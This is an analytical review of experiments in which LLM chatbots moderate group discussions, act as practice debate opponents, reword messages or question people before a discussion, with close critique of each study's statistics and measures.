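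The scoring might also favour the groups with the bot. GPT-4o's scoring matched that of two of the researchers on 80% of a sample of 100 comments, and its mistakes may not be spread evenly between groups with and without the bot. People who answer the bot are likely to borrow its wording, which comes from the list, so GPT-4o may detect their arguments more easily than the same ideas in someone's own words.

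Repeated arguments still have some value. The researchers' hypothesis was about the arguments people engage with, whether by introducing them or responding to them. A group that discusses reliability because a bot brought it up has still discussed it. However, a passing mention adds as much to the count as a careful rebuttal. The experiments show that discussions covered more arguments, but they did not measure the quality of deliberation.

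### Participation and the feeling of being represented

Vuk and colleagues expected the bot to even out participation, because people with minority views might speak up once someone had voiced a missing argument. They report no effect, but their analysis could hardly have found one, because it divides each person's number of comments by their group's average and then compares the average of these ratios between conditions.

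Suppose five people write five comments each. Every ratio is 1. If one person writes 21 comments and the other four write one each, the ratios are 4.2 for the first person and 0.2 for each of the others, and their average is again 1. The average stays the same however unequal the group is, apart from small deviations when the researchers exclude someone from the sample. To detect inequality, the researchers would have needed a measure of the spread within each group, such as the standard deviation that Kim and colleagues used.

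Experiments with other LLM facilitators suggest that participation is hard to even out. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 138 groups a facilitator whose tasks included nudging quiet members. The number of words each person wrote was about as unequal in these groups as in the groups without it. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people decided how to divide donations among charities. Participants preferred having an LLM facilitator, mainly because they found it inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

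People felt less included with ArgumentBot. The representativeness score averages ratings of how well the discussion represented a person's own views, how freely they could express themselves, and whether it included the perspectives of underrepresented groups. In the second experiment, this score fell significantly in three of the four bot conditions. People in all four conditions also rated their opportunity to take part lower. The effects are small. A drop of 0.19 standard deviations means that a random person from the control group gives a higher rating than a random person from the bot condition about 55% of the time.

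It seems odd that people would feel less represented in a discussion with more arguments in it. In every bot condition, participants reported seeing more arguments that were new to them, but they did not report a wider range of viewpoints. Participants in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), who discussed ethical questions with LLM "peers", similarly said that diverse ideas were not enough to give them diverse perspectives. They wanted detailed reasoning from someone with a distinct identity. When a bot adds an argument such as "AI can reduce costs", nobody in the chat holds it or will defend it.

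The fixed schedule may also have contributed, since three messages in ten minutes can interrupt a conversation that was going well. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an LLM scored each possible intervention by the facilitator from 0 to 100 for how much it would help, and the system posted one only if it scored above 70 and nobody had written anything in the meantime. Groups with this facilitator chose the best job candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% without it. However, the experiment did not compare adaptive timing with a fixed schedule, and the hiring task had a correct answer, which most political questions lack.

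### Does it matter if people know that the bot is an AI?

Vuk and colleagues conclude that ArgumentBot is no less effective when people are told it is an AI. That would be useful to know because laws such as the EU's AI Act require disclosure. They base this conclusion on a difference of −0.08 standard deviations between the moderator labelled as an AI and the unlabelled one (p = 0.573).

A high p-value means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. The standard error is about 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval for the label's effect runs from roughly −0.20 to 0.04. The unlabelled moderator's entire effect was 0.23, so the label might do nothing or might remove most of the benefit. The group averages are consistent with a moderate loss, since the gain was 2.0 arguments without the label and 1.2 with it.

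To show that disclosure causes only a small loss, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest loss they could accept, say 0.05, and then show that the interval excludes anything larger. This takes many participants, because halving the interval's width requires about four times as many.

The comparison also works only if participants who saw no label believed that Alex was human, and Vuk and colleagues report no check of this. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% to 66% of participants in each condition suspected that their discussion included an AI, including 61% when there was none. Many people may have suspected the same of Alex, a moderator that started every message with "Have you considered", and the label would have told them nothing new.

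Other evidence suggests that labels do little once people are reading a message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans were shown AI-written messages about public policies, and the messages were about as persuasive with a label as without one.

But disclosure might also keep people from joining a discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described deliberations to a sample of German adults and varied whether a human or an AI would run them. People were less willing to take part in the AI version and expected it to be worse, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Vuk and colleagues contrast this "AI penalty" with their own results, but the two findings are compatible. Vuk and colleagues' participants had joined a paid study before they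 encountered Alex, so the experiment could not detect anyone who would have stayed away. If sceptics stay away from real consultations, the bot would narrow the range of views before the discussion starts.

### Would it work on a partisan issue?

The researchers chose AI in healthcare partly because people are still open to unfamiliar arguments about it, and they acknowledge that the bot might do worse where views are entrenched. Most people have already heard the main arguments about abortion or immigration, so the bot would have fewer new ones to add. People are also more likely to see an argument on these topics as belonging to one side. A bot that asks a group of committed opponents of immigration whether they have considered its economic benefits may look like an activist.

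The number of arguments could still rise in such a group, because people who attack the bot's argument have to mention it. A test on a partisan issue would therefore need to measure how people respond, for example with the DQI's code for respect toward counterarguments. It would also need like-minded groups, which most need the missing arguments. Vuk and colleagues did not sort people by opinion.

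Experiments on how groups respond to disagreement from an AI have had mixed results. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one dissenting "junior". When an LLM regularly posted counterarguments in the form of questions, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. When it also passed on the junior's objections as if they were its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), AI team members with a contrarian persona made discussions worse and made people feel less safe.

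*Beyond argumentation* reports that an AI that asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position moderated extreme views on gun regulation, a partisan issue. But the AI talked with people one to one and contributed no arguments of its own, so the result is little evidence about ArgumentBot.

Healthcare AI is a particularly awkward topic for testing the effect of labeling a bot as AI. When "Alex (AI Moderator)" praises the reliability of AI, some people may dismiss the praise as self-promotion, while others may see the bot's competence as evidence that the praise is right. Neither reaction would occur in a discussion about closing Market Street, so the label's effect could be larger or smaller in that discussion.

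### Who writes the list

The bot can add only arguments that are on its list, so whoever writes the list decides what counts as missing. ArgumentBot's list contains 17 arguments in favour of AI in healthcare and 21 against. If a group has made ten of the arguments in favour and two of those against, 19 of the remaining 26 are against, so an argument picked at random will probably be against too. The bot thus moves a one-sided discussion towards the balance of its list, which is an improvement only if the list is fair.

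A list can be unfair even if every argument on it is true. ArgumentBot's list has separate items for "diagnosis speed" and "timeliness of diagnosis", although both are mostly about finding illnesses sooner, so the bot has two chances to raise this benefit. Someone who wanted to favour one side could split that side's arguments into many small ones and merge the other side's into a few. For Market Street, a list with separate entries for road safety, noise, air quality and play, but only one for "economic effects", would make the shopkeepers' case look like a minor objection.

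The list can also omit arguments. Vuk and colleagues point out that theirs contains expert and mainstream ideas but no fringe opinions, and suggest this as one reason some people felt less represented. Because the scoring uses the same list, a patient's account of being misunderstood by a doctor adds nothing to the count unless GPT-4o matches it to one of the 38 arguments. *AI Within Online Discussions* (2024) warns that argument mining, the automatic detection of arguments in text, can exclude minority voices and favour people with more education.

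An LLM could decide what is missing without a list, as in Fulay and Roy's (2025) *The Empty Chair*. Their tool transcribed the discussions of a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and invented absent stakeholders, often local business owners, who raised objections. Delegates said it brought up perspectives they had overlooked, and some groups asked an expert panel about small businesses as a result. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear what they would have asked without the tool. One delegate feared that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

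This approach works for any topic, but it lets a model choose the missing views. The model's answers may have a political slant, and Fulay and Roy note that it tends to represent minority opinions less accurately. Vuk and colleagues published their list, so critics can read all 38 arguments, object to any of them, or propose others.

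## Chatbots as opponents in practice debates

In a practice debate, a person argues a political question with a chatbot in private, without having to reach a decision. Teachers have long used debates between students in a similar way, but many people avoid political arguments, and a chatbot saves them from having to find a willing opponent. The hope is that people who practice with a chatbot will then treat human opponents more fairly. Most researchers have tested this by asking people how they see those who disagree with them.

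### Do the others have good reasons?

*Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (Farag, Brand and colleagues, 2022) aimed to help people see good reasons for views they opposed, whereas earlier debating systems aimed to win an audience's votes, change someone's position or get a donation. Before and after a conversation about veganism, Brexit or COVID-19 vaccination, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that those on the other side had good reasons for their position. A higher rating afterwards counted as a success even if the person's own position stayed the same, as when a vegan remained vegan but gave meat-eaters more credit.

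The researchers first had five postgraduate students pose as the chatbot. The students could search thousands of arguments from the debating website Kialo, and used them in about two thirds of their replies, usually after rewording them. The researchers then trained an argument-based model on 123 of these conversations and compared it with a model that drew on Wikipedia. A third bot made small talk about holidays and weekends, to show how much the ratings change without any discussion of the topic.

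| Conversation partner | Rated conversations | Average change in "good reasons" | Rating rose | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden human | 120 | 0.35 | 36% | 12% |
| Argument-based model | 150 | 0.22 | 24% | 11% |
| Wikipedia-based model | 150 | 0.23 | 28% | 11% |
| Small talk | 50 | 0.08 | 12% | 8% |

Only the hidden humans did significantly better than small talk. Farag and colleagues conclude that both models can improve attitudes, but their lead of about 0.14 points could easily be due to chance, because the control group had only 50 people. People found the argument-based model clearer and more engaging than the Wikipedia-based one, but it did not make them any more open-minded. Being clearer and more engaging would still matter outside an experiment, where people can leave whenever they like.

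The rating depends only loosely on the chatbot's arguments, as one of the printed conversations shows. A participant wrote that COVID-19 vaccines "are good for us". The Wikipedia-based model replied that it didn't know about COVID-19 and brought up vaccines for typhoid and shingles. It gave no reason to refuse a vaccine, yet the participant rated the other side's reasons more highly afterwards.

### Defending one's own view or the other side's

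To practise, Ruth could defend the closure of Market Street against a bot that argues for keeping the cars, or she could argue for the cars while the bot defends the closure. Research on classroom debates supports the second option, because students who played devil's advocate became less polarised. Psychologists explain this by self-persuasion, the idea that people's own arguments change their attitudes more than arguments they hear.

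In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared defending one's own view with arguing against it. Their preregistered experiment had 527 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot based on the LLM GPT-5.1, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The chat began with an imagined party at which an outspoken acquaintance, played by the bot, made a provocative remark about an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. The participant had to take the opposite position, so the researchers determined which side each person argued by choosing the bot's position.

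Participants made an argument, responded to the bot's reply and wrapped up, for up to three sub-topics. Half the dialogues took about 16 minutes or less. The researchers also varied two other features at random:

- In a debate, the bot took a tone like "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In a discussion, its tone was more like "Help me see what I'm missing..." and it looked for common ground.
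- Some participants could earn an extra £1 if they changed the bot's mind in a debate or showed it its blind spots in a discussion.

This produced eight kinds of dialogue. Fourteen days later, the researchers invited participants back to do the same task on a new issue, such as the war in Ukraine. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but believed they were supplying data to train one. The bot's purpose was therefore covert until the researchers explained it at the end.

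The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how favourably people see their own political side and the other. Zhu and colleagues measured it by asking participants about people who agreed or disagreed with them on the issue. The gap narrowed more among participants who had defended their own view than among those who had argued the other side (d = 0.21, p = 0.008), the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues had predicted. With an effect of that size, a random person from the first group would show a larger improvement than a random person from the second about 56% of the time. Participants who had defended their own view also moved further towards the other side on the issue itself (d = 0.20, p = 0.021).

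The likely reason is that the choice of side also determines which arguments a person hears. If Ruth defends the closure, the bot presents the shopkeepers' case. If she argues for the cars, the bot defends her own opinion, probably in better words than she would have found, and rebuts her arguments against it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing their own views defended so well discouraged people from reconsidering them. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people are better at judging others' arguments than their own.

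Persuasion seems to account for only part of the result. In a statistical analysis of possible pathways, changes of opinion explained 15% of the advantage in affective polarisation. The rest may have come from the bot's apparent willingness to listen, or from people learning that the other side is more reasonable than they had imagined.

Of the people told to argue against their own view, 17.3% did not. The researchers kept them in the analysis, which preserves the random assignment but makes the comparison less clear. Leaving them out gave a similar pattern with less statistical power.

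### Does the chatbot beat an essay?

To justify its use, a chatbot should do better than an essay, which is cheaper and cannot mislead anyone with invented facts. When results were pooled across all eight kinds of dialogue, the chatbot did not reduce affective polarisation more than essays did, nor did it make people better at taking the other side's perspective during the task (state empathy). However, the results differed between the two sides.

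| Side argued | Outcome | Chatbot compared with essay |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Affective polarisation | Larger reduction, d = 0.33 (p = 0.058) |
| Own | Movement towards the other side's opinion | More, d = 0.43 (p = 0.017) |
| Own | State empathy | Higher, d = 0.74 (p < 0.001) |
| Other | Affective polarisation | No clear difference, d = 0.08 (p = 0.681) |
| Other | State empathy | Lower, d = 0.53 (p = 0.024) |

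A practice debate with a chatbot can easily do better than writing an essay in defence of one's own view, since that essay exposes the writer to no opposing arguments. It is harder to do better than an essay for the other side, which makes the writer think through the opposing case with nobody there to refute it.

These comparisons are imprecise because the essay groups had only 58 people, or about 29 per side if the split was even. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 0.33, calculated from the p-value, runs from about zero to 0.67, so the chatbot could be anywhere from no better than an essay to considerably better. Zhu and colleagues recruited mainly to compare the dialogues with each other and acknowledge that they had too few participants to make strong claims about AI. Unlike the chats, the essays also involved no back-and-forth, so even a clear advantage for the chatbot could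 have come from the dialogue rather than the AI. An online debate with another person would be a better comparison.

People who had argued the other side against the bot showed no gain in general perspective-taking during the first session, but by the start of the second, two weeks later, they scored 0.58 points higher on a questionnaire about it (d = 0.17, p = 0.029). The researchers compare this to a "sleeper effect", in which a message works only after people have forgotten why they discounted it. Ruth might forget the bot's eloquent defence of the closure sooner than the arguments for the cars that she had worked out herself.

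This finding is exploratory. The researchers did not preregister the analysis or adjust the p-values for the number of tests, and they had only ten people in the essay group for comparison. A third of participants did not return for the second session, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out. Over the whole study, neither side's perspective-taking changed significantly.

The immediate gain for people who defended their own view had also disappeared by the second session. But that session asked about opponents on a new issue, so their feelings towards opponents on the first issue may or may not have lasted.

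### Tone

For people who argued against their own view, the discussion reduced affective polarisation more than the debate did (d = 0.26, p = 0.021) and gave better results for empathy and support for democratic norms. For people who defended their own view, the tone made no significant difference. The £1 bonus did not reduce affective polarisation, although people in debates reported more critical reflection when they could earn it (d = 0.70, p = 0.002).

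Other evidence suggests that tone also matters for people who defend their own view. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,035 Americans, in which chatbots argued against participants' most polarised opinions. One bot was firm and direct. Another also made counter-arguments, but acknowledged participants' points and asked questions. A control group chatted pleasantly about a non-political topic. Counter-arguments made opinions less extreme than the control chat did. Compared with the firm bot, the second bot made people warmer towards human opponents, readier to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, and more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

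Zhu and colleagues may have missed such a difference because even their debating bot ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, which could have softened a combative exchange. The two "friendly" bots also differed, in that one looked for common ground while the other showed that it had understood an objection. The second approach may do more for someone who came to defend a position.

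An aggressive opponent may still be useful for some purposes. Thitaree Tanprasert and colleagues (2024) tested debate chatbots on 36 people who had just watched a YouTube video supporting their own opinion on either tipping or online meetings. The chatbot then took the other side. Its style was either persuasive, explaining the advantages of its position while showing understanding for the viewer's, or eristic, attacking relentlessly. According to 류's (2024) summary of *Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube*, neither style changed opinions significantly. People mostly examined the persuasive bot's arguments, but worked on strengthening their own when they faced the eristic bot. They also liked the eristic bot less, and some thought it was arguing for the sake of it.

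If this holds in larger samples, the eristic bot would be good preparation for defending the closure at a hostile council meeting, but a poor choice for someone who wants to understand the shopkeepers.

Tanprasert and colleagues also gave the bots profile pictures that matched or did not match the participant's ethnicity and gender. A persuasive bot that appeared to come from a different group did the most to make people re-examine their own assumptions. But 36 people is a small sample for testing how two features combine, and neither topic divides Americans by party.

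### From the chatbot to a person

People may report more respect for their opponents and still treat the next one badly, so in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students talk with a chatbot and then with a person. The students first spent five to ten rounds with a bot based on GPT-3.5, an older LLM, discussing whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One version of the bot opposed whatever they wrote, one reinforced it, and a balanced one gave an argument for each side.

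The students then discussed the same question by text with a "real person", a research assistant who had not seen the earlier chat. The assistant disagreed at first and gradually moved towards consensus, following a script that kept the assistant's arguments the same for every student.

| Bot | Students | Changed opinion after the bot | Trust in the bot (1–7) | Replies to the person that showed agreement | Replies that showed disagreement |
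|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 4.56 | 31% | 14% |
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 5.49 | 39% | 11% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 5.17 | 49% | 12% |

The finding on trust is the strongest of these. Students rated the opposing bot nearly 1.3 standard deviations lower on trust than the balanced one, a difference large enough to detect even in a sample this small. Part of the problem was that the bot had been instructed to disagree every time, so when students adopted its position, it switched to the one they had just left. Two students complained about this. A practice opponent with a fixed position would avoid the switching.

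The finding on opinion change is much more fragile. The difference between the opposing and balanced bots has a p-value of 0.03, which the researchers did not correct for the three comparisons they made. If one fewer student in the opposing group had changed their mind, p would have risen above 0.05. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 53 percentage points, so the effect could be very small or very large. The researchers also state in their summary that the opposing bot changed significantly more opinions than the reinforcing one, but the test for that comparison was not significant.

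A third of the students also changed their opinion after talking to a bot that agreed with everything they wrote, which is another reason for caution. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and many students probably had no firm opinion on such an abstract question. The researchers also recorded these changes before the discussion with the person began, so they do not show that anyone was more open-minded with a human opponent.

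The agreeable language does come from the human discussion. The difference between the reinforcing and opposing bots looks convincing (p = 0.008 after correction), but the test assumes that the 502 exchanges are independent, and each student contributed about six. If the correlation between a student's replies is even 0.2, the exchanges carry about as much information as 250 independent ones, and the difference is no longer significant. It is also debatable whether more agreement is an improvement. A student who writes "You make a good point" may have weighed the argument or may just be imitating the bot's politeness.

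The students' comments bear more directly on fairness. Among those who liked the person, 13 from the opposing group praised the person's reasoning, while nine from the reinforcing group mentioned friendliness or other personal qualities. The person's arguments followed the same script in both groups, so the opposing bot may have taught students to pay attention to arguments. The numbers are too small to establish this, but it is worth testing in a larger experiment.

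### The bot's apparent party

Political opponents usually support a party, and people have expectations about what that party's supporters think. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's party and opinion separately. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and write down their opinion. Each participant then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers predicted that chatbots that defied partisan expectations would have the biggest effect, because a Democrat learns little from another Republican who disagrees.

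The measure of affective polarisation was participants' warmth towards their own party minus their warmth towards the other party, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The average gap at the start was 47.5 points. The table compares three of the bots with the fourth, a supporter of the participant's own party who agreed with them.

| Bot | Affective polarisation | Main source of the change | Satisfaction with the chat (1–5) |
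|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | −5.3 | Warmer towards the other party | −0.28 |
| Co-partisan who disagreed | −3.1 | Cooler towards one's own party | −0.80 |
| Opponent who disagreed | −3.0 | Warmer towards the other party | −0.71 |

The largest effect, about 0.18 standard deviations, came from a conversation with hardly any disagreement. It is close to the difference that Zhu and colleagues found between the two sides of an argument. People also came to think that supporters of the other party were 11.3 points closer to their own position on the issue. If they had exaggerated the distance, as partisans often do, this change made their view more accurate. If most of the other party really does disagree with them, the bot has given them a false impression, which is still recorded as less polarisation.

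The disagreeing co-partisan is a doubtful success for a different reason. It narrowed the gap between how much people liked their own party and the other party, but mostly by making them like their own party less. The effect also appeared only among Democrats.

The bot most relevant to practice debates is the opponent who disagreed, and the evidence on it is unclear. Only 63% of the people who talked to it, and 54% of those who talked to the disagreeing co-partisan, reported that the bot had mostly disagreed with them. The researchers had told the bots to stay civil, and many participants apparently mistook politeness for agreement. When the analysis included only people who had recognised the bot's position, the disagreeing opponent no longer had a significant effect on affective polarisation, but the two bots that took unexpected positions still did. That subset is no longer random, however,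 since people who notice polite disagreement may differ from those who miss it.

The study also had no control group that skipped the conversation. All the effects are relative to talking with a co-partisan bot that agreed with the participant, which may itself have made people more partisan. Some of the apparent reductions in partisanship could therefore come from the agreeing bot raising it, not from the other bots lowering it.

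The disagreeing opponent got the best discussion out of people. Kim and colleagues scored participants' messages on seven features of their language, such as hedging, questions and toxicity, and the total score was highest for this bot. People wrote it more elaborate replies that responded more closely to what it had written, even though they thanked it less and used fewer positive words. The score does not measure whether people gave good reasons, which the DQI's justification code is meant to measure, but responding to an opponent's points is part of deliberation. However, people enjoyed these conversations less than those with an agreeing co-partisan and were less willing to have more of them. All three bots in the table also lowered people's trust in AI, and the two unexpected ones lowered it most.

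In a follow-up survey at least a month later, the effects on affective polarisation had disappeared. Participants' own positions had not shifted even at the start. But people who had met the disagreeing co-partisan still saw a larger distance between their own position and their party's.

### Designing a practice opponent

The evidence best supports having Ruth defend the closure against a bot that argues for keeping the street open to cars. Zhu and colleagues planned this comparison in advance and ran it with more than 400 people, although the result contradicted their prediction. The bot should acknowledge her good points, keep to its position, and make clear that it disagrees, so that she doesn't take its politeness for agreement. If a teacher wants her to argue for the cars instead, a collaborative tone becomes more important, and an essay might work just as well. A party label makes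 little sense for a street closure. On a national issue, an opponent who agrees with her might warm her feelings most, but she would get no practice in arguing.

These choices make the debate fairer only if the operator wants that. In the same set-up, the chatbot argues fluently to Ruth for whatever position the operator picks, and bots built to persuade work the same way.

Researchers don't yet know whether such practice has a lasting effect on how people treat an opponent. They could find out by asking participants, some weeks later, to summarise a real opponent's argument, and then asking the opponent whether the summary is fair. They would also need to give participants more practice, since most people in these experiments talked to a chatbot only once or twice.

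## Assistants that rephrase messages or ask questions before a discussion

Some assistants help people reword a message before they send it, and others ask people questions before a discussion starts. These assistants stay out of the argument itself, so researchers can observe whether conversation between people improves.

### Politer messages about guns

For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them chat online in October 2022. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early LLM. The assistant held back that person's first message of more than four words, then a message in every other turn, and offered three rewordings each time. The person could send one of the rewordings, edit it or keep the original.

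Each rewording used a different technique for making the other person feel understood. The table gives invented examples of the techniques applied to Owen's post about Market Street.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Original | "Leave it open. This is a daft idea from people who don't think." |
| Restatement | "You want children to be able to walk to the library safely. I'd still leave the street open." |
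| Validation | "I can see you care a lot about this. I'd leave the street open, though." |
| Politeness | "I'd prefer to leave the street open, if possible. I'm not convinced by this idea." |

None of the rewordings gives a reason for keeping the street open, so Owen would still score 0 for justification on the DQI. But the restatement mentions the children's safety, which would raise his score for respect toward counterarguments from 0 to 2 even if he hadn't read Ruth's post.

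People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. The new messages contained more hedges, agreement and positive emotion than the ones they replaced.

The assistant benefited its users' conversation partners most. If it had made at least one suggestion, the partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, on questions such as whether they had felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect and listen to opponents on gun policy in general. The users did not find the conversation any better, but their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners'.

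In chats long enough to include all four planned suggestions, the partners gained about 6 points in reciprocity. Only 44% of participants were in chats that long, and people who keep talking to an opponent are probably more patient than average. Argyle and colleagues therefore compared them with people in equally long chats without an assistant. The comparison is fair if the assistant did not affect who stayed, and the researchers report several tests that support this assumption.

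The assistant caused no additional change in opinions about gun regulation. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring, because they wanted to improve conversations without pushing anyone towards a position. They contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no lasting effect on conversation quality or reciprocity.

These ratings measure how people felt about the conversation and their opponents. The researchers point out that studies of deliberation usually look at other things, such as the rigour of the arguments and evidence. A pair could exchange polite messages without giving any good reasons and still rate the conversation highly.

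### How the tone of a message affects the reply

If politer messages also get better replies, a rephrasing assistant could improve the discussion itself as well as people's feelings. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, tested whether they do with 3,303 party supporters in the United States and Britain. Participants gave their opinion on a political issue that mattered to them. They then read and answered a counter-argument written by GPT-4, which the researchers presented as a social media user's reply. The researchers randomly varied four features of the counter-argument.

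Three people coded the answers. An answer counted as high-quality if it gave a clearly linked reason or showed willingness to compromise, and contained neither disrespect nor an attack on a party.

| Feature of the counter-argument | Compared with | Increase in high-quality answers |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful tone | Sarcasm or ridicule | 9 percentage points |
| Factual evidence | An expression of anger or sadness | 6 |
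| Openness to compromise | A statement that compromise is unlikely | 5 |
| No party named | The writer's party named | 4 to 5 |

Adding up the separate effects of all four features gives an estimated rise in the share of high-quality answers from 24% to 47%. Among the roughly 300 people who saw either the best or the worst combination, the share was 47% for the best and 29% for the worst. The 95% confidence interval for this 18-point difference is about 7 to 29 points, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

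People tended to answer in kind, replying to ridicule with disrespect and to evidence with reasons. Some effects went beyond imitation. People were more likely to give a reason for their own position when the counter-argument signalled openness to compromise, and they were less often rude when it cited evidence. Both features helped about as much in sarcastic messages as in respectful ones.

This might explain why the people who used Argyle and colleagues' assistant became more respectful. They may have received politer replies because their messages were politer. They may also have adopted the tone of the messages they were sending, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

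Respect and evidence made people more willing to accept that there are valid reasons for other views, but none of the four features changed people's position on their issue or how certain they were of it. Participants had chosen issues they cared about, on which opinions are hard to move. They also all read a counter-argument, so the study compared styles of counter-argument and did not test whether reading one persuades people.

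The exchange was imaginary and ended after one answer, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last through a long argument. The comparison for evidence is also unusual, because the emotional messages contained no argument. The 6 points therefore measure the benefit of giving an argument over only expressing emotion, and are of little use for comparing good arguments with bad ones.

An assistant can easily supply the respectful tone, which had the largest effect. Adding an offer to compromise is riskier, because the user may not mean it. If the assistant added "I'm open to a trial" to Owen's post and he sent it anyway, Priya might spend an evening working out a plan he would never accept.

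### Seven minutes of questions

When an assistant only asks questions before a discussion, participants write all their own messages. Li and colleagues tested a chatbot of this kind with groups that each discussed one of three American policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, live facial recognition by the police, or work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. After reading a factual introduction, each participant spent seven minutes talking to the chatbot, writing answers to fixed questions, or watching an unrelated video. Participants who had done the same activity then discussed the policy by text in groups of three for ten minutes, without any AI.

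The chatbot's instructions were to help people state their view and main reason for it, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and understand how an opponent might reason. It had to keep its replies to two or three sentences, take no side, and neither praise nor criticise anyone's position. It could mention one opposing consideration but not a series of objections, which might have made people defensive. The written questions covered the same points.

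The table gives the differences in average DQI score as Cohen's d. The p-values for all groups are corrected for the three comparisons, and the others are not.

| Comparison | All 391 groups | 303 groups with opposing views | 88 groups without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and video | 0.31 (p = 0.026) | 0.38 (p = 0.007) | 0.04 (p = 0.861) |
| Chatbot and written questions | 0.27 (p = 0.039) | 0.30 (p = 0.028) | 0.07 (p = 0.745) |
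| Written questions and video | 0.05 (p = 0.704) | 0.08 (p = 0.569) | −0.04 (p = 0.875) |

The written questions had no detectable effect on the discussion, although they called for the same kind of reflection as the chatbot. They also left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did (d = 0.14, p = 0.041). This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory that people mostly find support for what they already think when they reason alone, as they did with the written questions but not with the chatbot.

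The experiment does not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbot mainly helped groups that disagreed, though the conclusion is plausible because people with no opponent have few counter-arguments to respect. The chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.27 DQI points in groups with opposing views and 0.03 in the others. Chance could easily explain the difference between these figures, which has a standard error of about 0.18, calculated from their confidence intervals. The topic may also have mattered more than the agreement, since the researchers' percentages imply that about three quarters of the groups without opposing views were discussing public broadcasting.

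It is also uncertain which part of the discussion improved. Only one of the 21 comparisons between conditions on the seven DQI categories was significant, about as many as chance would produce. In that comparison, people gave better justifications after the chatbot than after the written questions (d = 0.27, p = 0.035). Scores for justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts at agreement were all higher after the chatbot than after the video, but the evidence for each is weaker than the evidence for the total score.

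Two transcripts suggest how the chatbot might have helped. Both participants strongly opposed facial recognition because of privacy. One answered written questions and conceded there that the technology probably helped to find criminals and missing people, but never mentioned this in the group, and told stories about police officers who had abused surveillance cameras. The other used the chatbot, which suggested that supporters might see the quick identification of suspects as a necessary trade-off. This person later told the group that the technology could help to find criminals and missing people, and explained why the privacy risks still mattered more. Both participants remained strongly opposed.

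The two had thought of much the same counter-argument, but only the one who had discussed it with the chatbot raised it in the group. The researchers chose the pair to illustrate their finding, so the example is not independent evidence. Some of the improvement may also have come simply from people knowing more. The chatbot told people who asked for facts to look them up, and more people in this condition reported searching for outside information than in the others.

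The chatbot affected the timing of people's changes of opinion. After the seven minutes, 30.1% of the chatbot group had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of the group given written questions and 17.4% of the group shown the video. The video group's ratings then shifted more during the discussion. By the end, the average shift was almost the same in all three groups, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on the seven-point scale, and its direction did not differ either. The chatbot therefore does not seem to have steered people towards a position, at least on these policies.

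Before the discussion, talking to the chatbot also improved people's understanding of their opponents' reasons by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the video. This difference was no longer significant after the discussion.

### One model as questioner and judge

The same LLM, Google's Gemma 4, asked the questions and scored the discussions. People who have just talked to Gemma might pick up phrases or patterns of argument that it rates highly, which would raise the score even if a human reader saw no improvement.

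To check the scoring, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro score all the messages again. Across the 391 groups, its averages had a correlation of 0.88 with Gemma's, which is high but leaves about 23% of the variation in one model's scores unexplained by the other's. A d of 0.31 corresponds to only about 2% of the variation between two conditions, so the whole effect could lie within that 23%. Gemma and Gemini are both Google models, so they may also share some preferences.

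The human ratings of 108 messages are also inconclusive. They agreed fairly well with Gemma's total scores but covered only 36 messages from each condition, far too few to detect an improvement of this size.

Li and colleagues report how well the scores agree, but not the size of the chatbot's effect on Gemini's scores. Calculating that is the obvious next step, since Gemini has already scored every message. A stronger test would have people score whole discussions without knowing how the participants had prepared.

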